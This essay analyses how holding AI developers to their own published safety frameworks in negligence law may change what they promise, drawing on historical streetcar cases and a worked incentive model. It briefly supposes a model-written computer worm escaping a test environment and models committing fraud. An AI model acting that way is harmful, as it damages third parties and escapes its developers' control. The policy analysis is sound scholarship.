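# Incentive effects of judging AI developers against their own safety frameworks

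## What does it mean to judge an AI developer by its own safety framework?

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). When an injured person sues a developer, or a regulator investigates one, the framework is an obvious standard to use, because a court can check whether the developer did what it said it would do. But developers write these documents themselves and can rewrite them, so a legal rule based on what a developer promised may change what developers are willing to promise.

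### Negligence, reasonable care and custom

In the United States, the default rule for accidental injury is negligence. Someone whose failure to take reasonable care injures another person or damages their property has to pay for the damage. A judge or jury, not the defendant, decides what level of precaution counts as reasonable care. A driver cannot lower the standard by announcing that he means to drive badly, and a driver who vows never to go above 20 miles an hour does not, on ordinary principles, become careless by going at 21.

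AI developers already owe this duty to everyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). In one of the article's examples, researchers at a company prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines all over the world. The machines' owners could plausibly sue under existing law, though it might not be easy. They would have to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss. The rules also differ in each of the fifty states, and in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models.

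Some activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, carry strict liability: whoever does them pays for the harm even after taking every precaution. If courts put frontier AI in that class, safety frameworks would matter much less to injured people, because liability would not depend on how careful the developer had been. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable but note that courts are reluctant to add activities to the class.

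"Reasonable" is a vague word, so courts look for firmer standards, including custom, meaning what firms in an industry ordinarily do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow safety customs and industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to the same article. In most fields that evidence is not conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless at once. The difference between custom and a company's own rules matters for incentives, because a developer can rewrite its framework on its own, while changing custom would require its competitors to change too.

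### What a framework contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and shows what a framework usually contains. The central part is a set of capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model severely dangerous without new protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Tests, which AI companies call evaluations, check whether a model is getting close to a threshold. Safeguards range from filters on what users can get out of a model to security against theft of the model itself. Governance rules and a revision clause set out who in the company makes decisions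 and how the company may change the document.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions on accountability and on updating the framework.

Some promises within a single framework are also firmer than others. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Anyone can check the publication dates to see whether it has done so. The same policy provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose aims Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Other promises require judgement to assess. OpenAI's framework, in the passages that METR reproduces, rules out releasing a model with capabilities that the company classes as High until safeguards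 "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and experts can differ over what is sufficient.

A developer and its outside reviewers can also disagree about thresholds. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 Risk Report and much other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A jury would face the same sort of question with less expertise.

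Anthropic can revise its policy fairly easily. The board can make changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so the policy itself doesn't require advance notice to the public.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such documents as part of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. More frameworks came out around the Paris summit of February 2025, and Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. Company frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and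 the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

A practice can become custom when enough companies adopt it. Wildeford describes firms adopting a precaution voluntarily, experts coming to approve of it, and the precaution becoming common, after which lawyers can use it in a negligence suit. In a statement that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic recalled its hope that policies like its own would "become voluntary industry standards or go on to inform AI laws". Once a precaution is customary, a court may compare even a developer that has promised nothing with competitors that have. But custom consists of what firms do, so a promise that nobody keeps would be poor evidence of it.

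### Five ways a framework can enter the law

People can mean quite different things by holding a developer to its framework, and a hypothetical case shows the differences. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before every release, outside security experts will spend two weeks trying to make the new model write malicious software. Under pressure to launch, the company skips this test for one model and relies on automated checks, which are all that its competitors run. A criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Suppose also that the outside experts would have found the weakness, so nobody disputes that skipping the test contributed to the death.

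A court might treat the framework as the whole standard of care and ask only whether the developer kept its promise. Under this self-set standard, the developer loses on the question of care because it broke its promise. A competitor that ran the same automated checks and suffered the same misuse, but had promised nothing, would have broken no promise. The developer would have won if it had promised only automated checks and run them, however poor they were.

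The court might instead let the patient's family use the framework as incriminating evidence. The jury would still decide what reasonable care required. The family's lawyer can argue that the developer knew of the danger, thought the outside test worth doing and could afford it. The developer can answer that the test went beyond what a careful company needed to do, and a jury that believes this will find for the company. A framework can help the family even if the developer kept every promise in it. Negligence law generally covers only foreseeable harm, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that courts are more likely to regard misuse as foreseeable when AI companies acknowledge the possibility.

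The developer may also want the jury to see the framework, along with its records of following it, as evidence that it ran a serious safety programme. Because the developer didn't run the outside test, this argument is weak on the one point that matters. It would be much stronger if the company had run the test and the criminal had succeeded anyway, but it still wouldn't be conclusive. Courts typically treat even compliance with official regulations as necessary but not sufficient for escaping liability, and it would be odd if following its own rules protected a company more than following the government's.

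A statute can turn the promise into a legal duty. SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. If the skipped test was part of a framework covered by such a statute, public officials could act on the omission even if no patient had died. The family's position is less certain. When a defendant violates a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. It is not obvious that they would do the same when the statute requires a company to follow its own rules. If they did, the standard the company set for itself would largely determine whether it was negligent.

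Finally, the framework is a public statement, and a false public statement can be deceptive. The wrong is misleading people, such as customers or investors, so it makes little difference whether the outside test was a sensible precaution. If the company had announced before the launch that it was dropping the test, the deception claim would mostly disappear, but the negligence claim would remain. A business that bought the model because of the promised testing would have more use for a deception claim than the patient's family, who had probably never heard of the framework.

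Something similar to the skipped test has happened, without harm. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. A self-set standard, taken literally, would make the three-day delay a failure of care, but a jury applying ordinary negligence would probably excuse it. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. That may well have been the right engineering decision. But a company worried about being held liable for missed deadlines would be expected to make the same change, and an outsider who sees only the new text cannot easily tell the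 two motives apart.

### The worry, and how a developer might respond

The main worry is that if a developer's liability grows with what it promises, the developer can reduce its liability by promising less, without making its models any safer. Developers that had promised the most would face the most liability, so the rule could discourage commitments that the public has reason to want.

The simplest response is to promise less. The developer in the example could delete the two weeks of outside testing from its framework and keep the automated checks. It could also make its promises vaguer. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is hard to break because it doesn't specify which tests are required. Or the developer could publish no framework at all, at least where no law requires one.

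A developer can also keep two documents, one for its legal obligations and one for its ambitions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, covers legal requirements in California and Europe. When OpenAI (2026) published it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic likewise lists a Frontier Compliance Framework beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It says it wants to keep the policy to its most central measures and deal with further legal obligations elsewhere. This is a reasonable aim, and having two documents need not weaken a developer's promises, but it may leave the more ambitious ones outside the document that a statute makes binding.

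None of these moves changes what reasonable care requires. A developer that deletes its testing promise removes a piece of evidence, and perhaps a statutory duty, but a jury can still ask why it did not test and look at competitors that did. The remaining response is to coordinate with those competitors. If all the leading developers adopt the same modest test, none of them stands out, and a jury that looks to industry custom for guidance will find that same test.

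## Where does the objection come from, and have courts accepted it?

The objection that companies will promise less if courts hold their promises against them dates back to at least 1898, when the Minnesota Supreme Court relied on it in a streetcar case. Judges have since largely agreed that a company's own rules do not set the standard of reasonable care, but they have disagreed about whether a jury may see the rules at all.

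### *Fonda* and the Minnesota cases

In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway Co.* (1898), a Minnesota Supreme Court case, the plaintiff was crossing a St. Paul street to catch an eastbound streetcar. The street had two tracks, just under four feet apart. By his account, he looked both ways before crossing and saw a westbound car more than a block away. The eastbound car arrived sooner than he expected and blocked his path. He turned to walk around the back of it, and the westbound car knocked him down. Witnesses estimated its speed at between seven and twenty miles an hour. A jury found the company liable.

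The trial judge had let the jury see the company's rules for operating its cars, as evidence of the care it owed the public. The Supreme Court thought the jury had ample grounds for finding the motorman careless, but it reversed because of several legal errors, including the admission of the rules.

Justice Mitchell, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that the plaintiff had not known of the rules, so they could not have affected how he crossed the street. He also held that the law sets a company's duty to others, and that private rules may be stricter or looser than the law. Some courts had reasoned that by adopting a precaution, a company admits that reasonable care requires it. Mitchell thought this unfair, because the more careful a company was in drawing up its rules, the worse off it would be in court. He wanted the law to encourage companies to require much more care of their staff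 than the law does. If the rules counted as an admission, whoever wrote them "would naturally find it to his interest not to adopt any rules at all". He compared the rules with repairs after an accident, which most courts already refused to treat as an admission of fault.

Mitchell left room for an exception if the injured person knew of a rule and had a right to count on it, because the rule would then bear on how that person behaved.

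Later in 1898, in *Isackson v. Duluth Street Railway Co.*, the same court set aside a $2,500 verdict for a man whom a streetcar had run over. The company's rule 9 told motormen to "keep a sharp lookout" for pedestrians and vehicles. Justice Buck reasoned that the plaintiff hadn't known about the rule and that jurors might take a sharp lookout to mean extraordinary care, when the law required only reasonable care. It is hard to see how a motorman on a city street could be careful without keeping a sharp lookout, so the distinction is a fine one. Buck praised strict rules for making employees more diligent, but he didn't repeat the prediction that companies would drop them.

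The court went further in *E. F. Gillespie v. Great Northern Railway Co.* (1914). Emmett Niles died during switching, when two railway cars rolled into three stationary ones that he was walking behind. His side argued that the railway's rules required nothing beyond what the law already did. Mitchell had said in 1898 that admitting such rules would do no harm, but the court excluded the railway's rules without examining his side's claim, saying that an inquiry into whether the crew had obeyed them "might easily confuse the jury". That reason for exclusion would apply even if lawsuits never led companies to change their rules.

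### Courts that let the jury see the rules

Massachusetts took the opposite course. Charles Stevens was driving a carriage in a funeral procession when a streetcar struck it from behind. The motorman had not sounded his gong, although the company's Rule 83 required it when passing vehicles. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, admitted the rule as evidence and awarded $6,500 in all. The state's highest court upheld the decision in *Stevens v. Boston Elevated Railway Company* (1904).

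Chief Justice Knowlton compared the rule to a city ordinance. In Massachusetts, breaking an ordinance was evidence of negligence but was not conclusive. He reasoned that a company has a duty to consider how to run its business safely, so the methods it adopts are some evidence of what it thinks necessary or proper. He viewed repairs after an accident differently, because an accident can reveal a danger that even a careful person had no reason to expect.

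Knowlton did not answer Mitchell's prediction about incentives. He mentioned *Fonda* only as the one contrary decision the court knew of, although *Isackson* had already followed it. Iowa's highest court had also reversed a verdict in *Mosnat v. Chicago & North Western Railway Co.* (1901), where the plaintiff had put in evidence a railway's entire rule book, which had 124 pages and at least 368 rules.

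By the middle of the century there were many decisions on both sides. Winters (1959) surveyed them in *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant's Safety Rules in a Negligence Action* and favoured letting injured people use the rules. Several of the uses he described don't require treating the rule as the legal standard. A rule that singles out a place or situation is evidence that the company knew of a danger there. In *Bryan v. Southern Pacific* (Arizona, 1955), the railway's rule required a crew member to go into an unguarded crossing before the crew sent loose cars across it. The court admitted the rule to show that the railway realised, or should have realised, the risk. A rule that prescribes a specific action is also evidence that the action is feasible, because the company presumably considered whether its staff could do it.

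The rule may also show that the company once held a different view of proper conduct from the one its lawyers argue at trial. Here Winters drew on Clarence Morris's 1951 article *Admissions and the Negligence Issue*, which he thought the best analysis of company rules up to then. Morris also treated the rules as admissions. On this view, a company can still explain an admission away, for instance by showing that its rule proved impractical or was stricter than necessary.

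### Compromises

Modern courts mostly admit company rules as evidence but limit what a jury may do with them. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart in Indiana and sued. Both sides agreed to let the jury see the store manual, which told employees to clean up spills at once. The judge told the jurors that breaches of the manual tended to show what Wal-Mart recognised as ordinary care. The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000, less 30 per cent for her own carelessness.

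In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. The court pointed out that a company may ask more of its staff than it believes ordinary care requires, and may have reasons unrelated to safety, such as attracting customers with clean floors or protecting its merchandise. Wal-Mart's opinion of ordinary care was also irrelevant because the legal test is objective. The court noted that, for the same reason, a company that sincerely believes it is being careful may still be negligent. Jurors could consider the manual but not treat it as the standard, and the court thought this approach encourages companies to follow best practices.

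Michigan's highest court took a similar position in *Meyers v. Rieck* (2022). A nursing home's standing order required staff to notify a doctor immediately if a patient vomited more than once in 24 hours. After Samuel Corrado vomited for the second time, a nurse waited 20 to 30 minutes before trying to call a doctor, and could not reach one. Corrado died in hospital. His estate argued that the standard of care was to obey the standing order, whatever it said.

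The court rejected this self-set standard for two reasons. Under it, a nurse who obeyed an order to wait a day before calling would have been safe from liability, however bad the order was. The court also accepted the discouragement argument, that a nursing home would have a reason to withdraw a strict order if the order counted against it. But the court held that the lower court was wrong to call all such orders irrelevant. A jury may consider one if the judge explains that it is evidence of the standard of care and does not set it.

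New York courts can consider a company's internal rules as evidence of negligence, but not rules that demand more than reasonable care. In 1936, a New York appeals court quoted Mitchell's reasoning at length in *Taddeo v. Tilton*. The state's highest court later decided in *Danbois v. New York Central* that it was unrealistic to treat a railway's rules as having no bearing on the public, though a judge might have to exclude a rule that went beyond reasonable care. The court restated that limit in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), a case about a convenience store that had sold alcohol to a minor, saying in a footnote that breaking such a rule is not evidence of negligence.

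*Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) applied the limit to an opera house. Under the Met's guidelines, staff were supposed to escort people to their seats with flashlights when the lights were low. Estelle Gilson sued after staff let an infirm man enter the dark auditorium without help. The majority held that the guidelines went beyond reasonable care, so ignoring them did not count against the Met. One judge dissented because he thought a jury should decide whether the staff had been careless.

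New York's approach answers Mitchell's objection where it is strongest, because the promises that go furthest beyond a company's legal duty are the least likely to be used against it. The approach also requires a judge to know where reasonable care ends, and it may lead lawyers to prefer sweeping language to a plain instruction such as Rule 83. In *Lesser v. Manhattan and Bronx Surface Transit Operating Authority*, a New York court held that a jury should not have seen bus rules telling drivers to "make every effort" to clear snow from the steps and to "take every precaution" for people's safety. But the flashlight guideline was specific and the court excluded it too, so sweeping language is not a reliable advantage.

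Section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow, contains the usual rule that a departure from custom is some evidence of negligence. Custom here means the practice of the community, or of others in similar circumstances, so a company that falls short only of its own stricter practice has not departed from custom.

Some states have not adopted the middle ground. According to an article on JD Supra, the Texas Supreme Court decided in *Fulgham* that a company's policies were no evidence of the standard of care. Massachusetts still admits safety rules. Either side may offer them under *Section 414 Industry and Safety Standards* of the Massachusetts Guide to Evidence, so a company can use its own rules in its defence. Winters opposed this because a company that could defend itself by showing it had obeyed its own rules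 would have a reason to write undemanding ones.

### Did anyone check whether companies weaken their rules?

None of these judges cited evidence that a company had weakened or withdrawn a safety rule because of a lawsuit. Mitchell thought this effect should be obvious "on a moment's reflection". In 2022 the Michigan court supported the same prediction by quoting earlier opinions. The Indiana court also cited no evidence for its belief that its own approach encourages best practices.

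Winters, who doubted the prediction, had no data either, but he gave two reasons. He thought the objection relied on the mistaken assumption that breaking a rule automatically makes a company liable, when in most courts the company can still persuade a jury that the rule was stricter than necessary. He also thought Mitchell's comparison with repairs was poor. A company deciding whether to make a repair may already face a claim from the accident that prompted it, and the repair could help the other side win. But when a company writes a rule, it is thinking about accidents that may never happen and that the rule makes less likely.

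His main reply was that companies write safety rules for their own benefit, because rules prevent accidents and accidents are expensive. Under workers' compensation laws, an employer pays for injuries at work even if nobody was careless, so it can save money only by having fewer injuries. Insurers press for better rules, managers don't want to hurt people, and a company that has no rules for a dangerous operation may be negligent for that reason alone. The other motives that the Indiana court mentioned in *Wright* support the same conclusion, since a shop that wants clean floors to attract customers will keep its mopping rule however courts use it.

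The Boston Elevated Railway seems to have kept at least part of its gong rule for 25 years in a state where the rule could be used against it. The company lost *Stevens* in 1904 because its motorman had broken the rule, Rule 83, which included a requirement that motormen sound the gong before starting. Winters's footnotes mention a 1929 suit against the company over a rule with the same requirement. This is weak evidence of how companies responded in practice, because court reports contain the rules that people sued over, not the ones that a company deleted or never wrote.

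USLAW's *Internal Policies That Manage Risk Without Raising Standards of Care*, written for a network of defence lawyers, warns that specific written policies have sometimes hurt well-meaning organisations in court, at least in states without New York's limit. So companies do hear from lawyers that a specific policy can be a liability, though this doesn't show how many act on the warning.

### From rule books to AI frameworks

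An AI developer writes its own safety framework, just as the streetcar companies wrote their rule books. Mitchell's argument that a private party cannot set its own legal duty therefore applies fully. Winters's more limited uses of a rule, as evidence of what its author knew and could have done, also apply fully.

The reply that companies need their rules anyway applies less well to AI developers' published frameworks. A streetcar company could not run its cars without telling motormen what to do, and an AI developer likewise needs internal procedures for testing its models, but it does not need to publish them. A developer worried about lawsuits could keep the procedures and withdraw the public promise, unless a law such as SB 53 requires a framework. The public would then lose a way to check on the company, even if the testing continued. The developer might gain less than it hoped, because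 an injured person's lawyers can often obtain internal documents once a lawsuit begins, which is how Corrado's family learned of the nursing home's standing order.

Publishing a framework also lets people read it and rely on it. The plaintiffs in the Minnesota cases lost partly because they had never heard of the rules. A hospital that bought an AI model after reading the developer's framework would be closer to Mitchell's exception. New York's intermediate appeals court, in its decision in *Gilson*, likewise left open the case of a plaintiff who had relied on a rule to her detriment. Like the man on Seventh Street, a bystander whom a criminal harms with the same model usually won't have relied on the rules.

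The streetcar cases concerned employees who disobeyed the company. When a developer skips a promised test, the decision may well come from the managers who approved the promise. That makes it harder to blame a careless subordinate and more natural to ask why the company changed its mind. The managers may have a good answer, such as that the test had proved useless.

New York's compromise would be hard to apply to AI. A judge can rely on long experience with theatres to decide that escorting everyone by flashlight is more than reasonable care requires. There is no comparable experience with tests for biological weapons capabilities, so a developer drafting a framework could not be confident that its most ambitious promises would be excluded from evidence.

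Courts that admit company rules also usually ask whether the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In a Massachusetts case that Winters describes, a freight train exceeded the railway's 25-mile-an-hour limit for such trains and hit a car at a crossing. The court would not assume that the limit was meant to protect people at crossings, since other trains went through them faster. A developer that broke a promise about biological weapons could likewise argue that the promise is irrelevant to a suit over bad medical advice from a chatbot.

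## When does the rule lead firms to promise less?

Justice Mitchell predicted in *Fonda* that companies would stop writing safety rules if courts used the rules against them. Whether a company would do so depends on what it gains from a promise, how often it expects to fall short, and what a jury does when that happens. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how these factors affect the decision.

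### A worked example

A company is preparing to release a model and can take low, medium or high care.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm to others | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Medium | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| High | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Expected harm is the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability. High care has the lowest total cost, but courts regard medium care as reasonable, perhaps because most of the industry does no more. A company that takes less than reasonable care is negligent and pays for the expected harm; otherwise, the victims bear the loss. Without any promises, the company chooses medium care because it costs the company only 30. High care would cost it 45, and low care would cost it 110, including payment for the harm.

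The company can also promise high care in its safety framework. If it makes this promise and honestly tries to keep it, customers reward it with extra business worth 20. That business comes from competitors, so the reward doesn't change the total for society. An honest attempt always costs 45, but it fails with probability *q*, and the company then delivers only medium care. For instance, the outside testers might start too late and run out of time before the launch.

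### The promise under different legal rules

Suppose first that courts apply their own standard and ignore the promise. A slip to medium care then costs the company nothing, because medium care is still reasonable. Promising high care costs it 45 − 20 = 25, which is less than 30, so the company makes the promise.

Suppose instead that the company is judged only against its own framework. It promises low care, delivers low care and pays 10. Society bears 110, the worst result in the table. The company would promise high care only if the reward for doing so exceeded 35, even if it were sure to keep that promise. Michigan's highest court saw this danger in *Meyers*.

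Under a third possible rule, courts apply whichever standard is higher, their own or the company's. A low promise then doesn't help the company, since it must take medium care anyway. But if it promises high care and slips to medium, it is negligent and pays 40. The promise therefore costs it 25 + 40*q* on average, which exceeds 30 if it slips in more than one attempt in eight (*q* > 0.125).

At *q* = 0.2 the promise would cost the company 33, so it drops the promise and takes medium care for 30. The total cost to society is then 70, compared with 65 under the promise. The 65 consists of 45 for the attempt, 12 for the harm when it succeeds (0.8 × 15), and 8 for the harm when it fails (0.2 × 40).

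Losing the promise harms society only when *q*, the chance that the attempt fails, is between 0.125 and 0.4. Above 0.4, society does better with plain medium care, because the company would be spending 45 for very little. Within that range, the harm is much smaller than under the pure self-set standard (5 instead of 45 at *q* = 0.2), because the court's own standard stops the company from going below medium care. Mitchell's objection is therefore much more serious against a rule that replaces reasonable care with the company's promise than against one that adds the promise to it.

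### Vague promises and uncertain juries

Suppose the company can also promise "appropriate safeguards" instead of staying silent. Nobody can show it has broken this promise, and customers value it at 3. Medium care with the vague promise costs the company 27, so the specific promise now has to cost it less than 27 instead of 30. It no longer does once *q* exceeds 0.05. A company that slips one time in ten would have stayed with the specific promise if the only alternative were silence, but it will switch to the vague one. The framework still looks like a commitment to safety to a casual reader, while society's total rises from 62.5 to 70.

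Vague wording can also have innocent explanations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found discretionary language and deferred commitments in developers' frameworks, but noted that these may be appropriate while nobody knows which practices will work. The company in the example knows exactly what high care is, but a developer writing about capabilities that no model yet has may not know what high care would involve.

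Most American courts do not treat a broken company rule as automatic negligence. Let *w* be the chance that a jury does so. The promise then adds only 40*qw* to the company's expected costs, so the company promises high care when its reward is greater than 15 + 40*qw*, where 15 is the extra cost of high care over medium. At *q* = 0.2, the company prefers the specific promise to silence if *w* is below 0.625, and to the vague promise if *w* is below 0.25. Jury instructions like those that the Indiana and Michigan courts favoured could therefore preserve many promises while still letting the jury see the rule. They would preserve fewer if fighting a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins.

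The example also assumes that everyone knows medium care is reasonable. If that is uncertain, promising can be safer than staying silent. Suppose juries would find medium care negligent one time in ten, even when the company had promised nothing. Promising nothing then costs the company 34. At *q* = 0.2 the promise costs 33, even if every breach counts as negligence, because the company usually delivers high care and no jury would fault it for that. This uncertainty may matter more to frontier AI developers, who have little case law to go on, than it did to a streetcar company.

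### When enforcement improves the result

The example so far assumes that the company always tries to keep its promise. If customers cannot tell whether it is really trying, the company could promise high care, deliberately deliver medium care and still collect the reward. When courts ignore promises, cheating costs the company only 10, compared with 25 for an honest attempt, so it cheats and society's total is 70. Under the higher of the two standards, cheating costs it 50, because it must also pay for the harm. At *q* = 0.1, its cheapest choice is then to promise high care and try to deliver it, which lowers society's total to 62.5.

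This possibility is realistic. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, judge that many AI labs disclose too little about their testing and safeguards for outsiders to easily verify safety claims. A deception claim might deter deliberate cheating without punishing honest mistakes, but someone would still have to discover the cheating.

Enforcement also gives a company a reason to slip less often. Suppose it could reduce *q* from 0.2 to 0.05 by spending 2 more on planning. If courts ignore the promise, the company gains nothing from this spending. Under the higher of the two standards, the extra planning lowers the cost of promising from 33 to 29, so the company spends the money and keeps the promise. Society's total is then about 63, better than the 65 when courts ignore the promise. The prediction that companies will promise less therefore applies best to slips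 that even a well-run company cannot cheaply prevent.

### Protecting the promise

A legislature could instead create a safe harbour, a rule that removes or reduces liability for companies that meet stated conditions. Suppose the law protects any company that promises high care and genuinely tries to deliver it. The company no longer pays 40 when it slips, so promising costs it 25 again, and society's total goes back to 65 at *q* = 0.2.

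The outcome depends largely on the floor, the minimum that a framework must promise to earn protection. If a promise of low care is enough, the company makes and keeps that promise, pays 10 and leaves society with 110, just as under the self-set standard. A floor at medium care would produce high care in this example, because the company still wants the reward that only a high promise earns, and it would stay protected if it slipped to medium care. But if the reward fell below 15, no floor would produce high care, because the company could take medium care, satisfy the court without any safe harbour and avoid the extra expense.

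The safe harbour must also apply only if a company genuinely tries to meet its commitments. If a company could qualify just by publishing an ambitious document, the safe harbour would protect the cheating described above.

### What the example leaves out

The company in the example can always pay, but a real developer might cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose the harm is a single disaster costing 4,000, with a chance of 2.5 per cent under low care and 1 per cent under medium care. A company with assets of only 1,000 would expect to pay 10 after a slip instead of 40, so it would keep its promise until *q* reached 0.5. But a company with assets of 500 would find low care cheapest, spending 10 on care and facing an expected payment of 12.5, and no promise would lead it to take more care.

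Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence law handles this problem better than strict liability does. He imagines a developer with less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost one trillion dollars with the first release and five trillion with the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the developer, so it has no reason to choose the first. Under negligence, it has a reason to take extra care, because that might persuade a jury that it was not at fault and so save the company. This incentive would weaken if the jury had to find negligence whenever the company had broken a promise, however careful it had been in other ways.

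The reward from customers may also vary rather than stay fixed at 20. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), research on product safety finds that reputation can push companies towards the right level of care even when customers know little about the risks. The effect weakens as competition grows, whether because there are more companies or because their products are more alike. If the reward fell from 20 to 14, the company would not honestly promise high care even if courts ignored promises, so it would be a mistake to blame its silence on the threat of lawsuits. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the related point that when one AI lab weakens its safety standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

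Business customers can bargain as well. A bank might refuse to buy a model without a specific testing commitment, which would make the vague promise worth much less than 3. Details like this can reverse an economic model's predictions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) discusses an earlier model in which weak safety regulation backfired. In the paper's own model, which includes competition and bargaining among the companies that buy AI, weak regulation does not backfire. The paper attributes the difference to the earlier model leaving out these features and simplifying costs.

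Employees can make it more costly to drop a promise. At *q* = 0.2 the company saves 3 by dropping it, so it would keep the promise if dropping it drove away researchers whose departure would cost more than 3. Ramakrishnan points out that in-house lawyers matter too. Under negligence law, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that meeting or exceeding best practice offers some protection from ruin. The same lawyer might also advise them to delete an ambitious sentence from the framework.

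A promise could also widen the range of harms for which developers are liable. Negligence law mostly covers physical injury and property damage, but Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a further duty to take care not to release models that commit fraud or other serious wrongs. One of his reasons is that many developers have told governments they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those commitments. He suggests it would be fair to stop the developers from denying the responsibility now. His argument applies even if no developer has broken a promise, and a company that accepted it might be more cautious the next time a government asked for voluntary commitments.

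Finally, the company in the example responds readily to the threat of paying damages, but the evidence that real companies do so is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies in which greater liability had little or no effect on product safety. If companies hardly adjust their precautions when liability rises, they may hardly adjust their promises either, although editing a document is much cheaper than redesigning a product.

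### The ratchet effect

The example covers a single release. Over several years, a company also has to consider what others will demand once they have seen what it can do. Economists call this problem the ratchet effect, and discussions of it go back to Soviet planning. Bhaskar (2014) describes how planners raised a factory's later targets if it met or exceeded its current one, so the factory made less effort in the present. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled the factory as weighing higher rewards now against higher targets later.

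*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyzes what happens when a planner can't make a binding commitment. The 1983 version of the paper sets out a two-period game in which the planner doesn't know whether a firm is highly productive. A productive firm earns more if the planner believes it is probably unproductive, so it has a reason to produce less than it could in the first period. The planner may respond by paying more for extra output than would be sensible in a single period, to get productive firms to reveal themselves. Freixas and colleagues expected similar effects in many long relationships, including taxation, where one side knows more than the other.

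Courts and regulators can't raise the targets an AI developer sets for itself, but they can raise the standard they expect it to meet. In the example with *q* = 0.2, suppose courts never hold a promise directly against the company, but might treat high care as the legal minimum next year if the company promises it this year. High care would then earn no special reward, since every competitor would have to provide it, and the company's cost next year would be 53 instead of 25. Staying silent this year costs it only 5. The company will therefore stay silent if it thinks the chance of a stricter standard is above about 18 per cent, even though courts would never hold the promise itself against it.

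A ratchet can also produce too much care. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, describes doctors who order extra tests to stay well clear of liability. As other doctors do the same, courts come to regard the extra tests as ordinary care, and cautious doctors have to do still more. One doctor's caution has little effect on the profession's standard, so no doctor has much reason to hold back. But there are only a few leading AI developers, so any of them might reasonably expect its own practice to affect what courts demand.

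The evidence on whether people hold back comes from employment, and it is divided. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) tested experimentally whether workers limit their output for fear that employers will respond to higher output by demanding more or paying less. They found substantial ratchet effects when there was no competition in the labour market, and almost none when there was. Developers cannot easily choose another court the way workers can look for another employer, but competition among developers could help in a different way. A company gains little by hiding that high care is feasible if a rival is going to show it.

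Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, studied senior managers using annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Employers raised targets after good results, but managers who had done well still tended to find their next targets easier, so the researchers rejected the idea that rising targets had weakened incentives. This tendency was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible, which fits the importance that Freixas and colleagues gave to commitment. A court would struggle to make such a commitment, because it cannot promise how later juries will treat a company's record. A legislature could do more, for example by fixing its requirements for a set number of years.

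### Testing less and disclosing less

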